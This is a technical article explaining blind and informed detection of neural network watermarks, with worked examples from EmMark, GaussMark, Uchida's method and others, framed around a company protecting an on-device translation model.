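# Blind and informed detection of model watermarks, and the choice for models on outside hardware

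## Model watermarks and the two kinds of detector

A model watermark is a hidden mark that the owner of a neural network puts into its weights or behaviour to recognise copies later. The idea comes from the watermarking of images, music and film, which are also expensive to make and easy to copy. A watermark does not prevent copying, but *Protecting artificial intelligence IPs* (Regazzoni, Palmieri and colleagues, 2021) explains that it discourages theft by making violations easy to identify. Identifying a violation requires a detector, which is a procedure that checks whether a suspect model carries a given watermark. Some detectors need the original, unmarked model, while others need only a secret key.

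Suppose a company sells a handheld translator that runs a language model on the device, so every buyer holds a full set of the model's weights. *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) contrasts this with a cloud service, whose users see only the model's answers. A buyer might copy the model onto more devices than the licence allows, or a stranger might extract it from an unattended unit. An engineer at the company later finds a model on a public sharing site whose translations are similar enough to their own model's to suggest copying. What does the company need in order to check whether it is a copy?

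### What the owner makes and keeps

A neural network consists of layers of numbers called weights. Each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, and anyone who has all of them and knows how the layers connect has the model. A language model may have billions of weights, which developers normally store as 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. This makes the model too large for a small device. Quantisation shrinks it by storing each weight as a small integer.

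In the scheme that Zhang and Koushanfar describe, software divides every weight by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. For N bits, the step is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1) − 1. If the largest weight in a group is 0.70, a 4-bit format has a step of 0.10, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 2. An 8-bit format has a step of about 0.0055, and the same weight becomes 42. A watermark is harder to hide in the 4-bit format because the smallest possible change to a weight is one step in a range of only fifteen values.

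The original model is the model just before the watermark is added. The marked copy is the watermarked version that the owner distributes. If the translator company quantises its model before marking it, the original is the unmarked integer model, and the full-precision model is an ancestor of that original.

The key is the secret data that determines where or how the detector looks for the watermark. It is often the seed of a random number generator, and Kutter and Petitcolas (1999), in *A fair benchmark for image watermarking systems*, add that there must be too many possible keys for an attacker to try them all. Many watermarks also carry a signature, a string of bits that can identify the owner, or the customer if each customer's copy has a different signature. Others carry no message, and their detector reports only whether the watermark is present. Li, Wang and Barni (2021), in *A survey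 of deep neural network watermarking techniques*, call the first type multi-bit and the second zero-bit.

A detector can err by missing a mark or by reporting one that is not there. The second error matters more to anyone about to accuse a competitor. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked models in which the detector reports the watermark. Suppose a signature has 40 bits, and each bit independently has a 50% chance of matching in an unmarked model. A detector that requires all 40 matches then has a false positive probability of 0.5^40, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, the figure Zhang and Koushanfar give for one layer of a 4-bit model. But some bits may be damaged in a stolen copy. If the owner accepts at least 36 matches out of 40, the probability rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁸. Both numbers depend on the assumption about how bits match, so an owner has reason to test the detector on many unmarked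 models too.

### Blind and informed detection

Suppose the key selects a weight whose original value is 3, and the owner adds a signature bit of +1, making it 4 in the marked copy. An informed detector has the original model, so when the engineer finds a 4 in the suspicious file, the detector subtracts 3 and recovers the bit. A blind detector doesn't have the original, and the 4 could be 3 plus 1 or 5 minus 1.

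Informed detection uses the original model or data taken from it. Blind detection uses the key and the suspect model, without the original. For a blind detector, the model's own weights act as noise when it reads the mark, an effect called host interference. The detector's designer has to overcome that noise, for example by spreading each bit over many weights, or choose a mark that is readable on its own.

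The terms "blind" and "informed" come from media watermarking. In *Informed Detection Revisited*, Bloom and Miller (2005) call a detector informed if it requires the original work, such as an image or a film, and blind if it does not. A few years earlier, Kutter and Petitcolas had called a system private if its detector takes the test image, the original and the key, and public, or blind, if it needs only the test image and the key. Their semi-private systems also do without the original, but the detector must already know which watermark to look for. These systems are blind by Bloom and Miller's criterion. Labels have been used loosely since, so it is safer to check what a detector takes as input than to rely on its label. For example, *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, uses "semi-blind" for methods that do not depend on the original but use the watermarked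 signal.

The early media schemes used informed detection. Research then moved to blind detection, which the field considered more challenging and more general, according to Bloom and Miller. The move also had a practical reason. *Digital Watermarking Security* describes informed detection as suited to ownership disputes, where the owner can supply both the key and the original, but useless in consumer electronics, because no player could store the original of every marked work it might play. That reason applies poorly to the translator company, which has only one original to store per release and has the disk space for it. It would apply much better to a detector that had to run inside the translator.

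An owner who marks a model for blind detection can still use the original to detect the mark. Kutter and Petitcolas observe that an embedding method designed for a blind detector always works with an informed one too, and is more robust with it. A method designed for an informed detector does not always work with a blind one, as the ambiguous 4 shows.

An informed detector can use just part of the original, and can use it for purposes other than subtraction. A model's embedding table holds one row of numbers for each word or word fragment. A thief can shuffle the table's columns, which reorders the numbers in every row in the same way, and adjust the rest of the model to match. The watermark is then no longer at the positions listed in the key. The extraction procedure in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) compares the suspect's table with the original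 to put the columns back in order before it reads those positions. Bloom and Miller report a similar use in film, where an informed detector used the original to cancel distortions introduced after the copy was marked.

### White-box, black-box and informed embedding

Blind detection is different from black-box checking, though people often confuse them. A white-box check reads the suspect model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A black-box check sees only the outputs. Whether a check is white-box or black-box depends on how much of the suspect model the owner can access, while whether it is blind or informed depends on what the owner supplies for the check, and all four combinations exist. Li, Wang and Barni's wording shows how easily the two distinctions are confused, since they explain black-box checks by calling the model's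 internal parameters "totally blind" to the detector.

*EmMark*, which compares the suspect model's weights with the original's, is white-box and informed. The first published model watermark, by Uchida and colleagues, is white-box and blind. According to Regazzoni and colleagues, an extra term in the training objective biases the weights of chosen layers to encode a string of bits, and the detector recovers the string by averaging those weights and projecting the result.

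Most black-box checks are blind and use a trigger set, a set of secret inputs to which the marked copy gives unusual, predetermined answers. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes the procedure as three algorithms. The first generates the secret inputs and their target labels, and the second trains the model on them along with its ordinary data. The third, which does not use an unmarked model, sends a verification set to the suspect model and reports the watermark if the share of predetermined answers exceeds a threshold.

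The remaining pairing, black-box and informed, sounds almost contradictory. Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, supply an example. The owner draws a small random number for every weight in one layer, from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ, and adds these numbers, the key ξ, to the original weights θ. The detector reads only a piece of text y and the prompt x that led to it. It feeds both to the original model and computes the gradient g of log p(y | x), that is, the direction in which θ would have to move to make this text more probable. If the text came from the marked copy, that direction should lean towards ξ. The detector measures the lean as

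ψ = ⟨ξ, g⟩ / (σ‖g‖)

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and ‖g‖ is the length of g. If text and key are unrelated, ψ follows the standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. This holds whoever wrote the text, a person or some other model, because the randomness is all in the key. The detector never touches the suspect's weights, yet it cannot take a step without the owner's. (An owner who has mislaid θ can recover it by subtracting ξ from the marked copy.)

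Block and colleagues built the method to recognise text, so to test a model with it, the owner must first collect some of the model's output. But the mark is in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the weights also copies the mark. Better-known text watermarks bias the choice of words as the owner's software generates text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) points out that these depend on that software, and they may not survive the theft of the weights alone.

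Informed embedding is separate from informed detection and concerns how the watermark is inserted. GlobalSpec's extract from *Digital Watermarking*, the textbook by Cox, Miller and Bloom, calls an embedder blind if it ignores what it could know about the work it is marking. An informed embedder examines the work first and fits the mark to it. Suppose again that the weights are integers, with odd numbers standing for 1 and even numbers for 0. To write a 1, the embedder changes a weight of 6 to 5 or 7 but leaves a weight of 5 alone. It has to look at each weight before deciding, but the detector only checks whether the number is odd, so the embedding is informed and the detection is blind. The theory behind such schemes is dirty-paper coding. *GaussMark* combines blind embedding with informed detection, because it draws its noise without looking at the weights and its detector needs the original.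 Readers therefore can't infer what the owner has to keep from the phrase "informed watermarking" in a title.

"Blind" has another meaning in some papers. *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2019) defines a "blind watermark" as one that the human eye cannot perceive. Its trigger images look almost the same as ordinary ones, which keeps a thief from spotting the owner's test queries and answering them at random. The detector compares the suspect model's answers with predetermined labels, so it is also blind in the usual sense, but the paper's definition does not require that.

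### Whether a neural network has an original

Li, Wang and Barni write that for neural networks "the distinction between blind and non-blind watermarking does not make sense". A photograph exists before anyone marks it, but they argue that if a network is watermarked during training, its weights and the watermark are created together, so there is never an unmarked version to set aside.

A network watermarked from the start of training has no unmarked original to compare it with, so its owner has to use blind detection. Uchida's method can mark a network this way, and so can a trigger set mixed into the training data from the start. Training a second network without the mark would not provide a usable original, because the two runs would end at different weights and the difference between them would contain far more than the watermark.

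The survey's general conclusion also rests on the claim that watermarks have to be embedded during training, because changing a network's weights directly would have an effect on performance that is hard to estimate. Later work has overtaken this engineering claim. An owner can mark a finished model and then run the usual benchmarks. *EmMark* alters weights after training and quantisation with no measurable loss of quality. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, rearrange the weights of finished language models without changing the outputs, and describe their setting as "non-blind white-box".

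There were also counterexamples in 2021. Regazzoni and colleagues list four moments that year at which a mark can go in: during training, during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), during distillation (training a new network to imitate an old one), and after the weights are final. An owner who adds the mark during fine-tuning or after the weights are final starts with an unmarked model and can save a copy of it. *Structural Watermarking to Deep Neural Networks via Network Channel Pruning* (2021) describes a scheme that encodes a signature in how much of the network it removes. The scheme cuts the signature into short segments, turns each into a number, and prunes a chosen channel at the corresponding rate. A detector has to compare the marked network with the unmarked one to work out what fraction was removed, so the paper calls the scheme "non-oblivious", an older word for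 informed.

So the distinction applies wherever an owner marks a model that already exists, though the owner need not use the original for detection. *AttestLLM* (2025), a scheme for language models on devices, adjusts a model's existing layers towards a signature, once before quantisation and again after it. Its detector extracts the signature using the marked layer's activations and a projection matrix, without the unmarked layer.

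The translator company should therefore find out when its mark was added. If the mark was added after training, an unmarked version of the model once existed. The company can then run an informed check on the suspicious file if somebody saved the unmarked weights before the first unit shipped, or if the scheme lets the owner reconstruct them, as *GaussMark* does.

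## Checking with the original model

If the translator company saved its unmarked integer weights, the engineer can subtract them from the weights in the suspicious file and examine the difference. EmMark, which Zhang and Koushanfar designed for quantised language models on edge devices, works this way. The model runs on the customer's device, but the detector runs wherever the owner keeps the original, so a model on outside hardware does not always need blind detection.

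### How EmMark chooses the weights

Because a single step matters so much in a 4-bit model, EmMark gives every weight two scores before altering any, and lower is better for both. The first concerns the model's quality:

S_q = |b / W|

where b is the signature bit, +1 or −1, and W is the integer weight. A weight of 6 scores 0.17 and a weight of 1 scores 1, because one step changes the 6 by a sixth but either doubles or erases the 1. The software treats weights at the very top or bottom of the range as zeros. Their score is then infinite, which rules them out, and no marked weight can overflow.

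The second score concerns robustness:

S_r = |max(A) / (A_i − min(A))|

Here A_i is the size of the activations in the weight's channel, which is the layer input that the weight multiplies. The owner measures these activations in the full-precision model. If they range from 0.1 to 10, a channel at 10 scores 1.01 and a channel at 2 scores 5.3. The channels with the largest activations contribute most to the model's answers, so a thief who scrambles their weights to destroy the mark also damages the model.

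The total score is S = αS_q + βS_r, and Zhang and Koushanfar set both coefficients to 0.5. In each layer the software collects the weights with the lowest totals as candidates, and a random seed picks the ones that will carry the mark. A 4-bit layer carries 40 bits, chosen from 2,000 candidates in the smaller models and 2,400 in the larger ones. If L is the list of chosen positions, the marked weights are

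W′[L_i] = W[L_i] + b_i

### Subtracting the original

To read the mark, the detector recomputes the scores, uses the seed to find L again, and subtracts the original weights from the suspect's weights at those positions. Here is the calculation for four weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | −3 | 6 | −4 |
| Signature bit | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
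| Marked copy | 6 | −4 | 5 | −3 |
| Marked copy minus original | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The numbers 6, −4, 5 and −3 would look ordinary to a thief. If the thief happens to raise the 6 to 7, its difference from the original becomes +2 instead of the expected +1. The detector then recovers three of the four bits, an extraction rate of 75%.

The owner has to keep:

- the original quantised weights, which the detector needs both for the subtraction and for recomputing the scores
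- the activations of the full-precision model
- the random seed
- the coefficients α and β
- the signature

The weights take up most of the space, roughly 1.4 gigabytes for a 4-bit model with 2.7 billion parameters and 35 gigabytes for one with 70 billion. The activations are small, but they depend on the text the owner ran through the model, so saving the measured values is safer than relying on measuring them again.

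The subtraction needs only the positions and the original values there. For OPT-2.7B, which has 192 quantised layers, that means storing 7,680 weights. But anyone can pick positions after the fact to fit a made-up signature. Zhang and Koushanfar's answer to such forgeries is that a real owner can derive the positions from the activations, so an owner who wants to use this defence has to keep the activations too.

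The scheme also assumes that the thief has neither the original quantised model nor the full-precision one, yet the models in the experiments are public. If a company takes an open model, quantises it with standard software and adds a mark, a thief can easily rebuild the original and subtract it from the marked model, just as the owner would. EmMark suits a company whose own training has made the weights different from anything a thief can download.

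### How much a match proves

Zhang and Koushanfar calculate the probability that an unmarked model matches at least k of the |B| signature bits as

P = Σ C(|B|, i) × 0.5^|B|, summed over i from k to |B|

where C(|B|, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of |B|. If the owner accepts 38 of a layer's 40 bits, there are 780 ways to miss two bits, 40 ways to miss one and one way to miss none. The probability then rises from 9.09 × 10⁻¹³ for a full match to 821 × 0.5^40, or about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

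The formula treats each bit of an unmarked model as a coin flip, so unmarked models should score about 50%, but in the experiments they scored 0%. Zhang and Koushanfar tested four: OPT-2.7B without the mark, the same model quantised with different software, and two versions that they fine-tuned before quantising. The first scored 0% because it is the original itself, so every difference is 0, which matches neither +1 nor −1. In the other three, some weights would probably differ from the original by exactly one step, and a few of those should match by chance, so the reported zeros may be rounded.

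All four models are close relatives of the original. In an unrelated model, the difference at a given position could be anything from −14 to +14 and would seldom be exactly the right value, so coin flips describe unrelated models poorly too.

The formula is still useful because it gives an upper bound on the false positive probability. The owner draws each signature bit at random, so in an unmarked model a difference of +1 or −1 matches the bit half the time, and any other difference never matches. The chance of a match is therefore at most 50% at each position. The bound applies to one signature and one suspect model. An owner who compares a file with the signatures of 10,000 customers has to multiply the bound by 10,000, which raises it from 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ if the comparison uses one layer. Using more layers easily offsets this increase.

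### EmMark's test results

Zhang and Koushanfar marked 8-bit and 4-bit versions of nine OPT and LLaMA-2 models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The detector recovered every bit from all 18 versions. This is not much of an achievement, since subtracting the original weights from an undamaged file always reveals the marks, and marks in randomly chosen weights were also recovered in full. The result for SpecMark, an older method for full-precision models, is more informative. Its extraction rate was 0%, because it spreads very small changes over many weights and rounding erased them in the quantised models.

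How much the scoring helps preserve quality depends on the model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The 4-bit OPT-2.7B had a perplexity of 14.61 both before and after EmMark, while random placement of the same number of bits raised it to 27.88. For the 4-bit LLaMA-2 models, random placement raised perplexity by at most 0.02. Marking takes only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per layer without a graphics processor, and OPT-2.7B could carry up to 100 bits per layer before its quality declined.

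The evidence on robustness is thinner, because it all comes from the 4-bit OPT-2.7B. In one attack, Zhang and Koushanfar added one step to between 100 and 500 random weights in every layer. With 300 changes per layer, the perplexity exceeded 100, which makes the model useless, but more than 99% of the signature survived. This is expected, because a layer has around 14 million weights, and even 500 random changes in each of the 192 layers would hit, on average, less than one of the 7,680 marked weights.

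The other removal attack is a better test. The attacker knows how EmMark works and ranks the weights in the same way, but uses a different seed, different coefficients, and activations from the quantised model. After 300 changes per layer, accuracy on the test tasks was below 20%, but the detector still recovered over 95% of the bits. For a single layer, 95% is 38 bits out of 40.

Neither attack quantises the weights again. Zhang and Koushanfar leave out fine-tuning because QLoRA, the usual method for quantised models, trains small additional matrices and doesn't change the integer weights. But a thief could convert the integers back to floating-point numbers, merge in the additional matrices and quantise the result. Many weights might then round to different integers, and it is unclear how much of the watermark would remain.

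A thief can also shuffle the weights. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* lists EmMark as vulnerable to this. This seems a little harsh, because an owner with the original model can undo the shuffle before subtracting, much as that paper's own detector does.

### Marking a model by rearranging it

Fernandez and colleagues use shuffling as the watermark. A neural network can store the same computation in many ways. Suppose a small network computes a = max(0, 2x) and b = max(0, 3x) and outputs 4a + 5b. If the owner swaps the two units, the first pair of weights changes from (2, 3) to (3, 2) and the second pair from (4, 5) to (5, 4). The swap changes the file without changing the output for any x.

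Rescaling works in a similar way. If one step multiplies a number by 2 and the next multiplies it by 6, the owner can change these factors to 4 and 3 without changing the result. Transformers, the networks behind language models, allow this wherever a linear layer follows a normalisation step. They also compare pairs of vectors, called queries and keys, by taking their inner products, which stay the same if the owner rotates both vectors by the same angle. Fernandez and colleagues call such changes invariants, and an owner can combine all three kinds in one model.

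To encode a message with an invariant, the owner draws 2^k random versions of it for each block of the network. With k = 8, choosing one of the 256 versions encodes a byte. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers. Permutations can store two bytes in each layer, or 64 bytes in total, and all three invariants together can store 160 bytes.

The detector needs the original model to read the message, because the order of a network's units means nothing by itself. For each block, it applies all 256 versions to the original weights and picks the result closest to the suspect's weights, measured by the sum of squared differences. Suppose there are only two versions and the original weights are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4). Version 0 gives (−0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and version 1 gives (0.4, −0.2, 0.9). After a thief fine-tunes the stolen model, its weights are (−0.18, 0.93, 0.37). The squared distance is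 0.002 to version 0 and 1.89 to version 1, so the detector reads a 0. Fine-tuning would have to move the weights much further to change the answer.

The experiments support this. Fernandez and colleagues altered 100 marked copies of the 7-billion-parameter model (only one for fine-tuning) and counted how many bytes the detector recovered. To save time, the detector normally used only 100 rows of each matrix. Where using the full matrices gave a different result, that figure is in brackets.

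| Invariant | Added noise | Quantisation to 3 bits | Removal of the smallest 50% of weights | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Rotation of queries and keys | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaling | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

Even the worst figure is more than enough. A random byte matches with probability 1/256, so the chance of 8 or more matches in 64 bytes is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one customer, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ if the owner compares the message with those of 100 customers. If half the bytes match, the probability is below 10⁻⁵⁸.

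The quick check took between 6 and 32 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the invariant, and up to 110 seconds for one with 70 billion parameters. Using the full matrices takes around 20 minutes, which is acceptable for an owner who checks a suspect model once before seeking legal advice. In theory, the marked copies produce the same outputs as the original, but rounding in 16-bit arithmetic changed some of the predicted words or word fragments, only 0.2% for a single invariant and 1.8% for all three.

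Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge the method's main weakness, which is that a thief who knows the method can rearrange the model without harming it, just as the owner can. If the thief shuffles the units again, the owner can still use the original to work out the total rearrangement, but cannot separate their own shuffle from the thief's, so the message is lost. The owner would still recognise the file as an unauthorised copy, but would not know who had leaked it.

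EmMark's signature is in the values of the weights, so it would still be there after the owner undid the shuffle. However, Fernandez and colleagues' marks survive rounding to three bits, and EmMark has not been tested in a comparable way.

### Keeping a sample of the original

Both schemes require the owner to keep the whole original. The standards body Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence (MPAI) has specified a much less demanding check, called No-Constraint Traceability. *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*, MPAI's technical specification, evaluates this method and two others (MPAI, 2026). MPAI's general assembly gave the specification final approval in May 2026 and decided to submit it to the IEEE, a larger standards organisation, according to MPAI's newsletter (MPAI, 2026).

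The key is a secret list of randomly chosen positions in the network. In fingerprinting mode, the owner records the original values at these positions and leaves the network unchanged. To check a suspect model, the detector reads the values at the same positions and computes their Spearman correlation with the recorded values, which measures how well the two rankings agree. Most of the tests use 512 positions. The recorded values and their positions fit in a few kilobytes, and the check takes a fraction of a second.

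This is informed detection because the recorded values come from the original model, but there is no watermark. The method also has a watermarking mode, in which the owner changes the selected values and stores the new ones. The detector then compares the suspect model with the stored values and uses nothing from the original, so detection is blind.

MPAI tested robustness in the watermarking mode, on two small image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet8. In VGG16 the correlation was still at least 0.998 after either ten further rounds of training or the removal of the smallest 90% of the weights. It was about 0.88 after quantisation to 2 bits, which ruined the classifier. The result for removing weights implies that the marked weights were among the largest in the network. In fingerprinting mode the sample would be random ordinary weights, and most of them would become zero. The correlation would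 then be closer to 0.5, which is still far too high to be a coincidence with 512 positions.

MPAI counts a model as recognised if the correlation is significant at the 5% level. This is too lenient for an accusation of theft, because one unrelated model in 20 would pass. The correlations in the tests are high enough to easily meet a stricter rule. With 512 positions, a threshold of 0.3 would let an unrelated model through less than once in a hundred billion checks.

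A sample has a serious disadvantage if a thief shuffles the network, because 512 scattered numbers are not enough to put millions of weights back in order. MPAI's tests don't include this attack. Disk space is cheap, so the translator company would do better to keep the full original and use the sample for quick first checks, for example on every new model that appears on a sharing site.

### What a watermark adds if the owner has the original

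In fingerprinting mode, the owner recognises a copy without having added a watermark. Why, then, would an owner who has the original and can read the suspect's weights need a watermark?

An owner who has the original model often doesn't need a watermark to establish that a file is a copy. Separately trained networks have unrelated weights at the same positions, while a stolen copy matches the original almost everywhere. Because the comparison uses millions of weights, the resemblance is harder for a thief to remove than a mark in 40 weights per layer. The owner in Fernandez and colleagues' method can also use this comparison to recognise a copy after losing the message.

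Comparing weights is less conclusive if the two models have a common ancestor. If the translator company and a competitor both fine-tuned the same open model, their weights would be similar even though neither had copied the other. The engineer could subtract the open model's weights from both and compare what each company had added, but checking for a watermark is simpler because the competitor's model would not carry it. EmMark tested this situation and found no trace of the mark in two separately fine-tuned relatives of OPT-2.7B.

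A watermark mainly adds a way to identify the leaker. If every customer has the same weights, comparing a leaked copy with the original can't show whose copy it was. The owner has to make the copies different before distributing them and record who received which. Film studios already do this. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes how they trace leaked films to the specific copy they distributed, and how marks in cinema screenings reveal where someone made an illegal recording.

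AI companies face the same problem. In early 2024 an unknown model called Miqu appeared on the internet forum 4chan and performed surprisingly well. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that users wondered whether the French company Mistral had leaked it deliberately. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. He did not say whether the watermark had helped to identify the customer. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* adds that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, so it also had a public ancestor.

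Giving each customer a different mark creates the risk that customers will compare their copies. If the company used EmMark with the same positions and a different random signature for each customer, any two copies would differ in about half of the marked weights and no others. Two customers working together could find these weights and change them. Fernandez and colleagues argue that combining several invariants makes such collusion harder, because the copies then differ almost everywhere, but they did not test collusion in their experiments.

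*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* tests whether the owner can identify customers who collude by averaging their copies of the model. Its scheme gives each customer a separate list of positions and adds noise to other weights to hide those positions. With Llama3-8B and one choice of settings, the owner could identify as many as eight colluders, but fewer with other settings. The paper also estimates the risk of blaming the wrong customer. Among 100,000 customers, the probability that anyone else's key would match a leaked copy is 0.007%, if each position passes the test independently and a wrong key passes at 20% of positions.

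The translator company must therefore decide before the first unit ships whether to mark the copies individually. Fernandez and colleagues needed less than eight seconds to mark a model with 7 billion parameters, so marking takes little computing time even for thousands of customers. Producing a separate file for each customer and keeping the records takes more effort. If the company ships the same file to everybody, it can still identify the model on the sharing site as its own, but it can't tell from the weights which buyer put it there. If the case goes to court, the company will also have to show that its original is not a forgery.

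## Checking without the original model

The translator company may no longer have its original model, or may not want to hand it to an outside examiner. The engineer then has only the key and the suspicious file, and must be able to read the watermark despite host interference. The first published model watermark, described in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), meets this requirement. Researchers still compare new schemes with it, as *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) does for image generators.

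### Reading one bit from many weights

Uchida and colleagues watermarked an image classifier built from convolutional layers. Each of these layers contains filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network slides across the image. The detector averages all the filters in one layer, position by position, to get a single list of numbers w, so the order of the filters doesn't matter.

The key is a matrix X with one row for each signature bit and one column for each number in w. To read bit j, the detector computes the projection of w onto row j:

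z_j = Σ X_ji w_i, summed over i

The bit is 1 if z_j is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative. Suppose w has only three numbers, and the owner wants the signature 1, 1:

| | Key row (1, 2, −1) | Key row (2, −1, 1) | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before marking: w = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.3 − 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.2 | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0, 1 |
| After marking: w′ = (0.35, −0.05, 0.05) | 0.35 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.2 | 0.70 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.8 | 1, 1 |

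The detector needs only w′ and the two key rows to read the signature. It never uses w.

### Training the signature into the weights

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss E₀, which measures the network's errors on its task. Uchida and colleagues add a second term:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σ [b_j log y_j + (1 − b_j) log(1 − y_j)], summed over all bits, with y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_j))

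Here b_j is the bit the owner wants, and y_j converts the projection into a number between 0 and 1. E_R is large when a projection has the wrong sign. In the example, marking raises y for the first bit from 0.45 to 0.55, and E_R falls from 1.14 to 0.97. Both bits are then right, but E_R is still well above zero, so training continues to push the projections away from zero. This gives the signature a margin against later changes. The coefficient λ, which was 0.01 in the experiments, sets how much the signature counts relative to the task.

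The method works because a neural network has many more weights than it needs, and many different settings of those weights perform about equally well. Uchida and colleagues wrote 256 bits into a layer whose weights were averaged into 576 numbers. The network's error rate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was 7.97% with the watermark and 8.04% without it.

They drew the entries of X at random from a normal distribution, which spreads each bit over all 576 numbers. They also tried keys that put each bit into a single number. With those keys, the error rate was 8.21%, and many of the layer's weights clustered around 2, which a thief could notice by plotting them. With the random key, the distribution of weights hardly changed.

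The layer can hold more than 256 bits. Li and colleagues report that it carried 1,024 bits without error, but that 28% of the bits were wrong with a 2,048-bit signature.

The verifier needs the key and the signature, and must know which layer to read. The key matrix for 256 bits has 147,456 entries, but the owner can store just the random seed and the software that generates the matrix from it. The calculation is small enough to run even inside a device.

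### How many bits have to match

If the owner drew X at random without reference to the suspect model, each projection of an unmarked model is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its weights are, so the bits match like fair coin flips. The coin-flip calculation gave only an upper bound for EmMark, but it is exact here.

An unmarked model matches an average of 128 bits of a 256-bit signature, with a standard deviation of √(256 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 8. Uchida and colleagues' unmarked network matched 120, one standard deviation below the average. A threshold of 192 matches, or 75%, is eight standard deviations above the average and gives a false positive probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Comparing a file with the signatures of 10,000 customers raises this probability to only about 2.4 × 10⁻¹².

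A damaged copy can still pass the same threshold easily. If a thief's changes flip each bit with a probability of 10%, the copy should still match about 230 bits, with a standard deviation of 4.8. The threshold is eight standard deviations below that expected count.

Shorter signatures need a larger share of matches to keep the false positive rate low. To keep it below 0.3%, *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (2021) requires 14 matches out of 16, 25 out of 32 or 44 out of 64. A percentage therefore means little without the length of the signature. *NWaaS* (2025) lists thresholds from earlier papers, including 69% for a 200-bit watermark and 61% for a 100-bit one. If each bit matches independently with probability 1/2, the 69% threshold has a false positive rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the 61% threshold about 1%. It is better to choose an acceptable false positive rate first and calculate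 the threshold from it, as *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (2023) does.

All these figures hold only if the owner chose the key independently of the suspect model. *FreeMark* (2024) tried 200 random keys on each of its models, and between 40% and 60% of the bits were wrong, which is close to chance. But someone who has the suspect model can make a key match by reversing the signs in every row that gives the wrong bit. To prevent this, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) accepts only a signature computed from the key by a cryptographic hash.

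### What Uchida's watermark survives

Uchida and colleagues trained the marked network a second time without the extra term, and all 256 bits survived, even when the first training had used a different set of photographs. They then removed the smallest weights in the marked layer. The detector still read every bit after they removed 65% of the weights, and 254 after they removed 80%. Small weights contribute little to the projections, so removing them does little harm to the signature.

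Adding a second watermark did more damage. When Uchida and colleagues wrote another 256 bits into the same layer, 30.9% of the original bits were wrong. That leaves 177 matches, which is below the threshold of 192 but still six standard deviations above chance. An owner who set the threshold at 168 would recognise the copy, with a false positive probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁷. A larger layer is a better solution. In one with 2,304 averaged numbers, the second watermark damaged only 0.4% of the original bits.

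The scheme can also identify a customer who leaks a model. Li and colleagues describe DeepMarks, which uses Uchida's method to write a different code into each customer's copy. The codes are chosen so that the owner can still identify customers who combine their copies to obscure the marks. In one such set of codes, 31 bits are enough for 31 customers, and the owner can identify up to five of them working together.

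### Marking a finished model

Uchida and colleagues also marked a finished network by resuming its training with the extra term. Its error rate was then 7.70%, compared with 7.66% after the same training without the term. They could also do this without the correct labels for the photographs, by using the finished network's own answers.

Uchida and colleagues concluded that changing the weights directly, without any training, was not effective. They looked for weights that gave the right projections and stayed close to the original ones. When they changed the weights enough to make all the bits right, the model's error rate rose from 8.04% to 10.57%. With smaller changes it was 8.52%, but a third of the bits were wrong. However, they were fitting 256 bits into one small layer, and a language model has far more room.

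*LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) watermarks finished language models by editing their weights directly. It is designed for open models that pass from one developer to the next, with each developer fine-tuning the model and adding a watermark. Someone who later checks for one of these watermarks probably won't have the version of the model from just before it was added, so the detector has to work with only the key of the developer who added the watermark.

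Software combines the key with each weight's position in the model and puts the result through a hash function. The output looks random but is the same every time. It determines:

- whether the weight takes part
- which signature bit it belongs to
- whether it counts with a plus or a minus sign

The signed sum of all the weights for one bit is a projection z, like the one in Uchida's scheme with a key that contains only +1, −1 and 0.

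The software makes sure that z is at least 0.5 to write a 1 and at most −0.5 to write a 0. If a bit should be 1 but z is −0.3, z has to rise by 0.8. If the software can edit 2,000 of the weights in the group, it moves each by 0.0004, up or down depending on its sign. If z is already 0.7, the software changes nothing. It writes each part of the signature into several weight matrices. To read a bit, the detector recomputes the groups from the key and combines the projections from these matrices, giving more influence to those furthest from zero.

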